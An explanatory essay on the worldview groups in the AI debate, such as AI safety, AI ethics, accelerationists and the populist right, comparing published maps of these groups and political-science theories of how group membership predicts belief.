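# Worldview groups in the AI debate: how membership is defined and how well it predicts what people believe

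## The groups usually named in the AI debate

Journalists and researchers often sort the people who build, study or argue about artificial intelligence into groups. The usual names are AI safety, AI ethics, accelerationists and, more recently, a populist right. Each is a worldview group, meaning a set of people who share core assumptions about AI as well as an identity or institutions. Other writers call these groups tribes, camps or factions. Readers use a person's group to guess what that person thinks. How accurate these guesses are depends partly on which groups there are, and the people who have listed them disagree.

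Michel Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* gives a longer history of the groups than most accounts. He wrote it as a talk for journalists new to AI, and it covers events up to December 2025. He counts a group as a tribe only if its members share something besides opinions, such as events, funders or online forums. Five groups meet this test: AI safety, AI ethics, effective accelerationism, the Tech Right and the populist base of the American right. Justen works at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and he discloses that Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work, also funds the center.

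### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most of the mental work people do, though writers set the threshold in different places. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) loosely defines alignment as the degree to which an AI system does what we want, and adds that people disagree about the meaning of "what we want". Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The paper notes that AI ethics researchers also use "existential" for threats to the existence of a particular person or community.

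The other terms refer to movements and ideas that influenced AI safety. The rationalist community formed around LessWrong, a web forum about thinking clearly and avoiding cognitive biases. Effective altruism is both a philosophy (using reason and evidence to do the most good) and the network of people who take it seriously. Longtermism is, loosely, the view that people who will live in the far future count morally as much as people alive today. Anyone who accepts this view has a strong reason to work on preventing extinction, because after extinction there would be no future people.

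### AI safety

Members of the AI safety community believe that AI may soon become powerful enough to act on its own in the world, that nobody yet knows how to keep such a system under control, and that the result could be a catastrophe as severe as human extinction. They want research on how to control advanced AI, and many want limits on its development.

Justen traces the community to the Extropians, a mailing list of the mid-1990s whose members hoped technology would free people from biological and political limits. The list popularised the term AGI. Its contributors included a teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Nick Bostrom, who later wrote the book *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky was at first enthusiastic about rapid progress, but by 2001 he was working on how to design a benevolent AI, and he never found an answer that satisfied him.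 His blog and the Extropian circle gradually turned into LessWrong, where people took AGI seriously in the 2010s, well before the mainstream did. Paul Christiano, one of the main developers of training AI on human preferences, posted there often. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, reportedly organised a LessWrong reading group while working at the payments company Stripe.

The other wing, alongside Yudkowsky's, formed around effective altruism and its largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Effective altruism started among Oxford philosophers and first focused on evidence-based giving to people in extreme poverty. Its leading thinkers then gave more weight to future people, and by 2019 they regarded rogue AI as the most pressing existential threat of the coming century. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* makes that case, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours built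 its advice on it. Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was sceptical of AI risk at first but made it an official area of grantmaking in 2016.

Both wings expect powerful AI soon and fear that it will end badly, but they quarrel, sometimes bitterly. Justen's example is Anthropic, which seven senior OpenAI staff founded in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leadership on safety. Many people around Yudkowsky see Anthropic as one more company building a dangerous technology, and a hypocritical one, while many around Open Philanthropy see it as the cautious company needed at the frontier. They argue that only a company with the most advanced models can do the necessary research on them, set standards its competitors feel pressure to match, and warn governments with authority when something goes wrong.

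In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, the physicist Max Tegmark splits the same community by policy. One camp wants to race to superintelligence safely, because someone will build it anyway and it had better be their own company or country. The other camp wants no race at all. Tegmark's split is close to Justen's but not identical, since a person can take Open Philanthropy's money and oppose the race. The person who reposted Tegmark's piece on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated, without a count to support it, that most of effective altruism was in the racing camp, and no longer identified with the movement for that reason.

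The community grew well beyond both wings in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, backed it. Both signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and so did the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The new members brought new worries about mass job loss and about AI concentrating power in few hands. Justen thinks much of AI safety is now united by the view that companies are gaining enormous power without answering for the harm they do to everyone else, and many people in AI ethics could agree with that view.

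### AI ethics

The AI ethics community focuses on harm that AI is already causing. Its members believe that AI systems reproduce the prejudices and inequalities of the societies that make them, that people with little power are harmed most, and that the companies and developers responsible should be held accountable. They think the problem is rooted in society, so they doubt that better engineering alone will fix it.

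The group took shape in the mid-2010s out of research on fairness and bias, in universities and inside AI companies. Justen attributes much of its early energy to findings of racial bias in facial recognition and in prison sentencing tools. Its best-known figure is Timnit Gebru, who studied bias in AI at Google until the company fired her in 2020, causing lasting controversy. Other prominent figures are Margaret Mitchell, Meredith Whittaker and Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. The group has an annual academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and research organisations such as the AI Now Institute. Mitchell and Gebru worked on "model cards", short documents that describe an AI model, which are now in wide use. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights also drew on the group's ideas.

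Justen thinks the community has since merged into a broader left-leaning opposition to AI, which adds complaints about water and energy use, copyright and the effect on critical thinking. He coined the name "Bluesky AI" for this coalition, after the social network where many of its members post. The label makes it harder to predict what a member believes, because it covers people who may agree on very little besides their opposition to AI, such as a researcher who measures bias in hiring software and a novelist angry about copyright.

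### Accelerationists and the Tech Right

Accelerationists believe that technological progress has done more for human welfare than anything else, and that slowing it harms people, such as patients who die before a delayed cure arrives. They suspect that governments would use AI regulation to gain control over citizens, and that large companies would use it to shut out small competitors and open-source projects.

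Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in late 2022. An anonymous user called BasedBeffJezos argued from physics that the universe tends towards civilisations that capture and use more and more energy, and that people should further this tendency, even if intelligence has to become non-biological to reach the stars. Most of the movement's admirers adopted a milder view. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, also became a vocal supporter.

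Fewer people call themselves e/acc now than in 2024. Justen writes that as much of Silicon Valley moved towards Donald Trump, the movement's outlook carried over to what he calls the Tech Right, whose leading figures are Andreessen and David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI czar. Its members have added a national argument to the older one. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes people who believe the United States could lose a race with China if it hesitates, and who therefore want one permissive federal policy instead of fifty state ones. The magazine considers them the smallest AI camp on the right and the most influential, because they have money and friends at the highest levels of government. Some of that money now goes into elections. Kate Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026) lists the main donors to the Tech Right's campaign network: Andreessen and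 his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, who reportedly organised the LessWrong reading group, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million.

### The populist right

Populists on the American right distrust large technology companies and see AI as those companies' latest way to gain power over ordinary people. They worry about jobs, what chatbots do to children, and the place of family and religion. Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, is the most outspoken of them on AI and calls what he fears "technofeudalism". Justen also names the Georgia politician Marjorie Taylor Greene.

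The American Conservative defines this group more broadly and calls its members the Skeptics. They include the Missouri senator Josh Hawley and the more conventional Republican governors Ron DeSantis and Spencer Cox. Many of them draw on Christian social thought, and they welcomed Pope Leo's encyclical on technology, *Magnifica humanitas*. Many also remember how the loss of manufacturing hurt American towns from the 1980s on, and expect AI to do the same kind of damage faster. They mainly propose safeguards, such as limits on minors' use of chatbots and on data centre construction. The group has fewer institutions of its own than the others, but it is organising. In September 2026, CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* (2026) reported on a conference about putting humans first in AI, where Bannon appeared alongside Sanders, the left-wing senator.

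Justen leaves out some well-known positions because nobody has built a community around them. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, for example, argue that AI is a "normal technology", transformative in the way electricity was. Many people cite them, but nobody holds conferences or lobbies politicians to promote the idea. Justen also leaves out China hawks, because nearly everyone in Washington wants to beat China and people use that aim to defend opposite policies.

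### Rival maps

Before ChatGPT, people usually divided the AI debate into two groups. Kelsey Piper (2022), in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, described some teams working on AI ethics, mainly bias and privacy, and others working on alignment. The article came out in August 2022, a few months before e/acc existed, so it could hardly have included accelerationists.

Bristow and colleagues call the division into an alignment side and an ethics side a caricature, though one with real differences behind it. They suggest that the deepest difference is over how likely it is that developers will eventually be able to build autonomous systems nobody can control. People on the alignment side think this will happen, while people on the ethics side think it negligibly likely or impossible for the foreseeable future. This disagreement affects their views on what is urgent, where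 money should go and whether the other side is arguing in good faith. Yet members of both sides think technology companies take responsibility too lightly, and they support many of the same policies. The paper also lists identities that fit neither side, including open-source developers, regulators, start-up investors and people outside the rich countries. Bristow and colleagues say they want less polarisation, which gives them a reason to emphasise the overlap.

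Other two-sided maps divide the debate differently. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* sets accelerationists against people who fear the pace of AI development. It quotes the list of enemies in Andreessen's manifesto, which includes "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management". Gebru and Yudkowsky are therefore on the same side in Andreessen's view.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders divide people in the AI debate into three groups in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier on Security, September 2023), based on the danger people talk about and the language they use for it. Doomsayers speak of safety and extinction, reformers of ethics and present injustice, and warriors of national security and competition. Schneier and Sanders have no separate group for accelerationists, and they place the investor Reid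 Hoffman, who wanted to speed up the technology, among the warriors.

Rhys Lindmark counted eight tribes in a newsletter post written around the time of the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training. He sorts builders by what they make or use, and worried commentators by when they expect harm. Among the builders, Shoggoth Summoners train the large models (a shoggoth is an H. P. Lovecraft monster and a running joke about language models), GPT Wrappers build products on top of them, and LLM Psychologists are skilled users. Among the worried commentators, AI Doomers expect harm in the long term, Alarmed Globalists in the medium term and AI Justice Activists today. Two tribes fit neither scheme. Progress Agnostics are not very worried, and Intelligence Aligners want to use AI to align AI.

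The French news agency AFP returned to three groups in September 2026. Its guide, *Doomers and boosters* (eNCA, 2026), lists doomers, accelerationist builders and a cautious middle of large companies. It separates them mostly by how fast they think AI should be developed, so Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, is in the same group as Yann LeCun, a scientist who thinks the warnings of existential danger are overblown. The guide has no group for AI ethics or the populist right.

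The table shows where five people land on four of these maps.

| | Justen | Schneier and Sanders | Lindmark | AFP, on eNCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| What sorts people | Shared beliefs plus a shared community | The danger they name and the words they use | What they build, or when they expect harm | How fast AI should advance |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | In no group | Warriors | Shoggoth Summoners, Intelligence Aligners | Cautious middle |
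| Elon Musk | In no group | Doomsayers | Alarmed Globalists | Doomers |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | AI safety, disputed | Not named | Shoggoth Summoners, through his company | Doomers |
| Timnit Gebru | AI ethics | Reformers | AI Justice Activists | Not named |
| Steve Bannon | Populist right | Not named | Not named | Not named |

Gebru's place hardly changes between maps, but Altman's changes with every one, for reasons that are each fair and can all be true at once. He is a Summoner because his company trains large models. Schneier and Sanders count him as a warrior because he asked for regulation that they thought would protect that company from competitors. AFP places him in the middle because OpenAI's leaders talk about AI's dangers while they press ahead. He also signed the extinction statement, so someone who sorted by signatures would have to put him in AI safety. The maps disagree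 most about people who run AI companies, whose stated fears conflict with their business.

The number of groups depends on the question each writer asks. Piper asked which dangers researchers work on and found two groups. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) asked what people are afraid of and listed five kinds of worry, from killer robots to privacy. The list names no communities, but one of the article's writers adds that a large share of the people who make the most extreme arguments about AI's dangers belong to effective altruism. In November 2026, Gage asked who is shaping American AI politics and with whose money, and identified six factions, including separate groups for AI Populists and MAGA Populists and a group of Pragmatists. The journalist Jasmine Sun, in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, describes AI populists as people who see the technology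 as the latest way for corporate elites to concentrate their power. She says the growing anti-AI coalition includes labour unions, environmentalists and social conservatives. McQue's guide for NPR, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), also describes a range of competing voices rather than two opposing sides. The American Conservative finds three camps on the right alone, and says the question of selling advanced chips to China cuts across them. Sacks and Huang favour the sales, while other conservatives just as friendly to AI oppose them.

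### Who drew the maps

Most of the people who have mapped these groups have some stake in what they describe. Justen's is the best documented. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists the Future of Life Institute and the effective altruism movement's infrastructure fund among his employer's funders, besides Coefficient Giving. Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Justen's guide does give AI safety the longest history and the most internal variety, while it covers AI ethics more briefly and gives it a nickname. But he also reports the accusations against Anthropic and describes the ties between its founders and his own funder, which a partisan would have had reason to leave out.

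Schneier and Sanders openly agree with the reformers, and their labels reflect this, since few people would choose to be called a doomsayer. Tegmark takes part in the debate he maps. Lindmark gets part of his income from private patrons, whom he thanks by name. *Views on AI aren't binary* has three writers, of whom one is an independent researcher and two work at universities, one of them with British public money from a training centre for "safe and trusted" AI. AFP, a news agency, declares no side, but its map has the largest gap because it leaves out AI ethics.

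The maps also share sources. Gage takes her election spending figures from a tracker run by Transformer, and Civic Tech Field Guide lists Transformer as a project of the Tarbell Center, where Justen works. The figures come from public filings, so anyone can check them. Gage rejects the tracker's two headings, "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety", because they obscure which factions are providing the money.

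## What makes people a group and not only people who agree

The maps differ partly because their makers have different ideas of what a group is. Semafor's list sorts people by what they fear, and two people can fear the same thing without knowing of each other. A worldview group needs shared assumptions and either an identity, meaning that its members think of themselves as belonging together, or institutions, such as a funder, a forum or an annual conference.

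By contrast, a person can hold a position alone. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) starts by defining AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. That definition includes someone who measures racial bias in hiring software, along with many members of the AI ethics community, so a researcher can evidently have the aim without belonging to the AI safety community. The paper then presents evidence that people in the AI safety community often speak and act in ways that do not fit the definition.

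Profession and employer are both poor guides to which group someone belongs to. Members of a profession share training but may disagree about everything else. *The Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a research seminar announcement from Princeton CITP, describes the AI safety community's members as spread across technology companies, universities and policy organisations. Members of different groups can also work for the same employer, as Anthropic's founders did at OpenAI until they reportedly lost trust in its leaders.

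People in a temporary alliance want the same thing for different reasons. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), the AI safety and AI ethics communities broadly supported the 2023 call for a pause, although the safety community treats alignment as a problem of control and the ethics community treats it as a problem of justice.

### Justen's four conditions

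Justen calls a collection of people a tribe if they meet four conditions:

- They regard AI as more than another product of the tech industry, and more than the thing they are paid to work on.
- They share core beliefs, assumptions and framings. A framing is a way of posing a question, for example whether AI is a tool to manage or an agent to control.
- They feel camaraderie with others who share those beliefs.
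- They share some community infrastructure, such as annual events, sources of funding, online forums or a corner of a social network.

He chose the word "tribe", which he does not mean as a compliment, because these groups create their own status ladders and sort people into insiders and outsiders.

The first condition excludes people who merely work on AI. Lindmark's *The 8 Tribes of AI* counts people who build products on top of language models as a tribe, while Justen would consider them only an occupation. But the condition also excludes anyone who thinks AI is just another tech product, even if they meet like-minded people every week and raise money together. The condition works better as a test of whether people care about AI beyond their job, regardless of how important they think it is.

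Justen seems to require a group to meet all four conditions, but several of his own tribes would have trouble meeting them. Camaraderie within AI safety is uneven because Yudkowsky's circle and Open Philanthropy's quarrel. The populist right has few institutions of its own. "Bluesky AI" includes people who may agree on little beyond disliking AI.

Perhaps a group only has to meet enough of the conditions. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein thought many ordinary concepts work like this. Fondazione Bassetti's *Living Together with AI* summarises his view that we often apply a concept to things because they resemble each other in overlapping ways, even when no strict definition fits them all. Card games and football are both games, though it is hard to name one feature that makes them so.

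Members of a worldview group must share core assumptions, but identity and institutions can substitute for each other. The early e/acc supporters therefore qualify, although they had a strong identity and little beyond a small community on Twitter. So does a researcher who shares AI safety's assumptions and lives on its grants but strongly dislikes the people at its conferences. If any three of the four conditions were enough, academic computer scientists would probably qualify too, even though they have no worldview in common, because they have annual conferences and common funders, many feel loyal to their field, and many regard AI as more than a job.

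Individual membership remains a matter of degree. The person who reposted Tegmark's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum no longer identified with effective altruism. That person would count as a member in a study that defines membership by forum use, but not in one that defines it by what people call themselves.

### Epistemic communities

Political scientists defined such groups long before the current debate about AI. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on expertise in world politics, Peter Haas (1992) wanted to explain how governments come to coordinate on technical problems such as the thinning of the ozone layer. He argued that officials often do not know what their country's interest is in such cases, so they turn to networks of experts, whose shared outlook influences how the officials define that interest.

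Haas calls such a network an epistemic community. Its members are professionals with recognised expertise and a claim to knowledge that policymakers need. They can come from different disciplines, but they must have four things in common. They share values that give them a reason to act, and causal beliefs about what produces a problem and which policies would change it. They also share tests of validity, which are their own standards for good evidence. Finally, they have a common policy enterprise, a set of practices they direct at the same problems because they believe this will make people better off.

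Two of these, values and causal beliefs, are enough to separate epistemic communities from most other groups in politics:

| | Shared causal beliefs | No shared causal beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared values | Epistemic communities | Interest groups and social movements |
| No shared values | Disciplines and professions | Legislators, government agencies and their coalitions |

In Haas's example, economists as a whole are a profession, but the Keynesians among them might be an epistemic community, because they also work together on projects that express their preferred ideas. Haas expects that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if new evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. One of the studies he introduces, on the management of whaling, distinguishes the scientists who studied whales, an epistemic community,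 from the industry's managers, an economic interest group, and from the environmentalists' lobbying coalition.

Haas also describes short-term alliances. When countries around the Mediterranean tried to control pollution, several groups of natural scientists worked with an ecological epistemic community. The scientists shared some of its causal beliefs and policy concerns, but not its full set of values, so Haas does not count them as members.

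Several writers have applied the idea to AI safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper critical of the movement, repeats a 2023 description of it as an epistemic community of researchers in alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models), evaluation, control and governance who share methods, overlapping funding networks and a commitment to addressing long-term and catastrophic risk. Including funding, which is not one of Haas's four requirements, brings this description closer to Justen's.

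*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* examines how the community develops its ideas and passes them on through online community-building (careers advice and web forums), forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. A newcomer who learns from a forum which forecasts to take seriously also learns what the community accepts as evidence, and shared standards of evidence are Haas's third requirement.

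AI safety fits Haas's definition even though its members disagree about whether to race to superintelligence, because he requires common practices aimed at a common problem, not agreement on every policy. The definition also fits the researchers at the centre of AI ethics. On its own, though, it would exclude half the groups in the debate, because accelerationists and right-wing populists do not claim authority as a network of recognised experts, and most of them would object to such networks steering policy.

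Haas's account of solidarity is still useful for all of them. Institutional ties and informal networks let members compare information and find moral support for beliefs that outsiders may look down on. LessWrong fits this description well in the 2010s, when few people elsewhere took AGI seriously. Haas adds that the same ties strengthen people's commitments and discourage them from recanting. If Haas is right, Justen's fourth condition, shared infrastructure, helps maintain his second, shared beliefs.

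### Advocacy coalitions

Paul Sabatier, another political scientist, studied how people get policies changed over a decade or more. The textbook chapter *Advocacy Coalitions* quotes the definition he and Hank Jenkins-Smith originally used, in which an advocacy coalition consists of people in various positions, such as officials, interest group leaders and researchers, who share a belief system and "show a nontrivial degree of coordinated activity" over time. Members don't need expertise, but they do need to act together, which can be as little as watching what allies do and choosing a strategy that complements it.

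Sabatier and Weible (2007), in a chapter of *Theories of the Policy Process*, describe the theory's three tiers of belief. Deep core beliefs are very general assumptions, such as those about human nature, the relative importance of liberty and equality, or the proper roles of government and markets. People form them largely in childhood and rarely change them. Policy core beliefs apply these assumptions to a whole policy area. They include views on whose welfare counts, how serious the area's problems are and what causes them. Secondary beliefs concern narrower matters, such as the rules of one programme or the severity of a problem in one town.

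In the AI debate, a general trust in markets would be a deep core belief. The belief that companies may soon build systems nobody can control would be a policy core belief, and an opinion about how many days a company should be given to report an accident would be a secondary one.

Sabatier predicts that members of a coalition will largely agree on the policy core and agree less on secondary matters. He also expects them to give up secondary beliefs before they admit a weakness in the core. If this holds for AI, knowing someone's group should help predict whether they fear losing control of AI, but help much less in predicting their view of a particular clause in a bill. Opponents can also agree on details. Around Lake Tahoe, people who wanted to develop land and people who wanted to preserve it might both accept limits on building on steep slopes, where erosion is severe. Support for the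 same rule is therefore weak evidence that two people belong to the same group.

AI safety is a hard case for the prediction. Sabatier and Weible count a policy preference as part of the core if it concerns the whole policy area, matters greatly to the participants and has divided them for some time. They suggest that such preferences may be "the stickiest glue that binds coalitions together". Whether companies should race to build superintelligence looks like this kind of question, and people in AI safety are split over it. By Sabatier's definition, the community may therefore be two coalitions that share a worldview.

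In a dispute over marine reserves in California, recreational and commercial fishers formed one coalition against the reserves but split into two subcoalitions within it because they disagreed about the causes of the underlying problem. People in AI safety, by contrast, mostly agree on the diagnosis but disagree about policy.

The evidence for the ranking of beliefs is mixed even outside AI. Sabatier (1991), in *Toward Better Theories of the Policy Process*, acknowledged that early applications had raised questions about the ranking and about the theory's neglect of people's interests. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, reported mixed results for a set of five hypotheses, including the ranking. Some coalitions kept their members over time, while members defected from others.

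Self-interest matters especially in the AI debate because many prominent people in it run companies. Sabatier and Weible cite a study of offshore oil leasing in which self-interest mattered more in organisations built around economic gain than in those built around a cause. A job at an AI company may therefore be weaker evidence of someone's convictions than a job at a campaign group.

The theory is also meant for mature policy areas, in which agencies, interest groups and research institutes have long had specialised units. In *New issues on the agenda*, Ingold, Wiget and colleagues ask whether the ranking of beliefs holds in young areas, and study four of them, including fracking and pesticide risks. AI policy is probably closer to these than to California water policy, where the same people have fought for decades. People in a young field may not yet have worked out which of their beliefs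 are core.

### The cases Justen leaves out

Justen leaves out "AI as Normal Technology" because it has very little community around it, though it offers plenty of beliefs. Narayanan and Kapoor published the essay in April 2025, and it became a standard view that others compare with their own. The team behind "AI 2027", a scenario associated with AI safety, wrote a piece with them about where they agree and disagree.

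The exclusion probably still holds in late 2026, but it depends on the lack of an organised community, which could change quickly, since a donor can found an institute in a few months. AFP's guide of September 2026 still had no such group, though this is weak evidence, because the guide has no place for AI ethics either. Haas's definition might be less strict than Justen's. He says that members of an epistemic community need not meet regularly in any formal way, so a loose network of experts who shared Narayanan and Kapoor's values and causal beliefs could qualify, though two authors with many readers are not yet such a network.

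Academic computer scientists are a community, but Justen excludes them because they have no shared, passionate ideology about AI's future. He also points out that they have lost influence, with 71% of new AI PhDs now going into industry and 20% into academia, compared with a roughly equal split in 2011. That loss doesn't affect whether they are a group, since none of his four conditions concerns influence.

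This exclusion is the safest of the three. Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, signed the statement on extinction, Narayanan and Kapoor at Princeton reject that way of thinking, and fairness researchers have their own academic conference. Like Haas's economists, academics include worldview groups but are not one themselves. They could still come to share an identity by opposing someone else. Justen reports that many academics doubt that AGI is near and that people in industry consider them out of touch for doubting it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual ecosystem apart from academia, which gives the two sides fewer chances to meet.

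China hawks share the goal of beating China but disagree about how to do it. On domestic rules in the United States, AI safety advocates have argued that regulation helps because it builds trust and so speeds up AI adoption. The Tech Right and OpenAI have argued that leaving companies alone helps. On exports, AI safety advocates and traditional national security hawks want to deny China advanced chips, while the Tech Right wants to sell them so that China comes to depend on American technology. In Haas's terms, China hawks share a value but not causal beliefs.

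Justen's exclusion of China hawks still makes sense if the term covers everyone who talks about beating China. The American Conservative found that people who are equally friendly to AI disagree about chip sales, which supports the exclusion. It is less convincing for the narrower set of security hawks who want strict export controls. They agree on the goal, on what would achieve it and on the policy, and if they also coordinate their lobbying, they meet Sabatier's definition of a coalition on export policy. Justen concedes that genuine China hawks exist in Washington, but he does not find them salient or coherent enough to count as a group. Schneier and Sanders did count them in 2023, as the "warriors", one of their three factions.

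A reader who commented on Justen's guide proposed another candidate, Catholic ethicists, who might lead a religious conservative coalition independent of Trump. They share the assumptions behind the Vatican's criticism of the "technocratic paradigm", and no other group in the debate has older institutions. The encyclical that the American Conservative's Skeptics welcomed has since strengthened the case. It is still unclear whether these ethicists see themselves as a group in the AI debate or only as Catholics who comment on AI.

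### The circularity problem

Justen, Haas and Sabatier all make shared belief part of the definition of a group. This is reasonable for describing the debate, but it causes trouble for anyone who wants to find out how well affiliation predicts belief. (Affiliation here means any tie that places a person in a group, such as a label, an employer or a funder.)

Suppose a researcher defines the AI safety group as everyone who thinks AI could cause human extinction, then surveys its members about that belief. All of them will hold it because the researcher used it to select them, so the survey provides no new information.

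The researcher could ask the same group about something else, such as a pause in AI training. The answers could then go either way, so the result would be informative. But it would measure how often two opinions occur together, and it would do so even if none of these people had ever met, joined anything or taken anyone's money. Whether opinions about AI cluster in this way is a separate question from whether affiliation predicts them.

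The problem is harder to see in definitions that combine beliefs with ties, as Justen's does. Suppose 100 people go to AI safety events and 70 of them expect a catastrophe. If attendance alone defines the group, guessing that a member expects a catastrophe will be right 70% of the time. If members must also expect a catastrophe, the other 30 people drop out and the guess is always right. But nobody's beliefs have changed, and a journalist who knows only that someone attended would still be right 70% of the time.

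Some published work on AI sorts people by belief. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) divides the debate into existential-risk proponents, accelerationists and critical AI scholars by how they assess risk, then analyses one founding text from each group. This is a sensible choice for a study of how each group's story about the future leads to policy proposals. But because the groups are defined by their views of risk, the study cannot show that membership predicts those views. Analysing one text per group also cannot show how much the members of a group differ.

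Sabatier's prediction is partly circular for the same reason. If a researcher finds coalitions by looking for shared policy core beliefs, the members are bound to agree on those beliefs. But the theory can still be tested fairly. It lists eleven components of the policy core, and Sabatier and Weible find that two or three are enough to identify at least two coalitions. A researcher could sort people by those and check whether members of each coalition also agree on the other eight or nine.

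A better solution is to decide who is in the group without looking at the belief in question. Weible did this in the dispute over marine reserves, after the political scientist Edella Schlager objected that Sabatier had given too little reason to think that like-minded people coordinate. He asked participants which organisations they tried to coordinate with, and compared the answers with their policy core beliefs. The groups that coordinated overlapped with the groups that shared beliefs, as the theory predicted, and shared beliefs predicted coordination better than perceptions of power did. This is evidence for the theory because the two sets of groups might not have matched. *The Advocacy Coalition Index*, by Satoh, Gronow and Ylä-Anttila, also treats similar beliefs and coordinated action as two conditions, and uses both to identify coalitions.

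A researcher could define groups in the AI debate by event attendance, grants, employers or co-authors. Whether a criterion is independent depends on the belief the researcher wants to predict. A signature on the extinction statement is useless for predicting whether someone takes extinction seriously, because that is what the person signed, but it is a fair way to test whether signatories also worry about job losses. A label has the same weakness to the extent that its meaning includes the belief. For example, people who call themselves doomers have already stated most of what they expect from AI.

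A membership criterion that is independent of a belief can still be causally linked to it. Funders may choose people who agree with them, forums attract the like-minded, and having friends in a group makes it harder to give up its beliefs. None of this makes the test circular, because receiving a grant from Coefficient Giving does not by definition mean fearing extinction, and some grantees may not fear it. These links would explain why affiliation predicts belief, if it does. To find out whether joining a group changes people's minds, a researcher would also need to know what they thought before they joined.

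## Shared beliefs and framings

People who call someone a doomer or an accelerationist usually assume that certain opinions about AI go together. They expect a doomer to fear extinction, but also to think AGI is near, to favour regulation and to doubt that anyone could simply switch off a dangerous system. Unless these opinions are correlated, knowing one doesn't help a reader guess the others, and the label conveys one opinion at best.

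### Constraint

The political scientist Philip Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, used "constraint" for whatever ties a person's opinions together. Static constraint is how well we can predict someone's other opinions from one of them. In Converse's example, an American who opposed expanding Social Security was probably a conservative, and probably also opposed nationalising private industry and steeply progressive income tax. Dynamic constraint is the probability that someone who changes one belief will feel bound to change others.

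Converse thought that logic explains little of why certain beliefs go together. It rules out some combinations, such as wanting higher public spending, lower taxes and a healthier budget all at once, but most beliefs that go together are not so tightly linked by logic. For example, visitors who knew the Amish were surprised to find that the Shakers, another religious community that had withdrawn from the world, prized technology and built a prototype of the washing machine.

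He gave more weight to social causes. A few people combine ideas into a system, which then spreads in "packages". People who receive a package learn that one idea goes with another, often without learning why. Sympathetic listeners therefore agree more on the details than they would if each had worked out the implications alone. Packages could also shape beliefs in the AI debate, where logic often doesn't determine which views go together. For example, people in AI safety who expect superintelligence soon disagree about whether to race towards it.

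To measure constraint, Converse compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a national sample of voters. Both groups answered similar questions on subjects such as employment, housing and foreign aid. He calculated how closely each pair of answers went together, on a scale where 0 means no connection and 1 means a perfect one. Pairs of domestic issues averaged .53 among candidates and .23 among voters, while pairs of one domestic and one foreign issue averaged .25 and .11. The candidates' opinions on domestic and foreign issues were about as closely connected to each other as the voters' opinions on different domestic issues.

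The voters' opinions sometimes went together in unexpected ways. Candidates who wanted federal aid for schools tended to favour an active foreign policy, as a newspaper reader of the time would have guessed. But voters who wanted federal aid for schools were less likely than other voters to favour an active foreign policy.

Converse also expected people who take an interest in a subject to have more closely linked opinions about it than the wider public. If he was right, opinions about AI should be most closely linked among people who argue about it regularly, who are also the people journalists quote. Guessing one opinion from another may work for them but fail for a typical software engineer.

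Rapoport pointed out that a correlation describes how consistent a whole sample is at one moment, but cannot show whether one opinion depends on another in any individual's mind. The same limit applies to surveys about AI.

### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for opinions that tend to go together among people who build and study AI. (P(doom) is the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The others included about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. About 10% replied, for a total of 111 respondents.

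That response rate is similar to those of other surveys of AI experts, but the people who answered may differ from the other 90%. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Even so, few respondents work on AI safety. His occupation percentages are consistent with 86 answers, including 57 from academics, 14 from people in industry and 8 from safety researchers.

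Field based his questions on 42 interviews in which AI experts had responded to arguments about existential risk. He used Claude, a language model, to extract their objections, then turned the top nine into statements that respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement, shortened | Share who agreed | View it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | Neither |
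| Some AIs may be moral patients, whose welfare we should care about | 57% | Neither |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | Neither |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | Controllable tool |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | Controllable tool |
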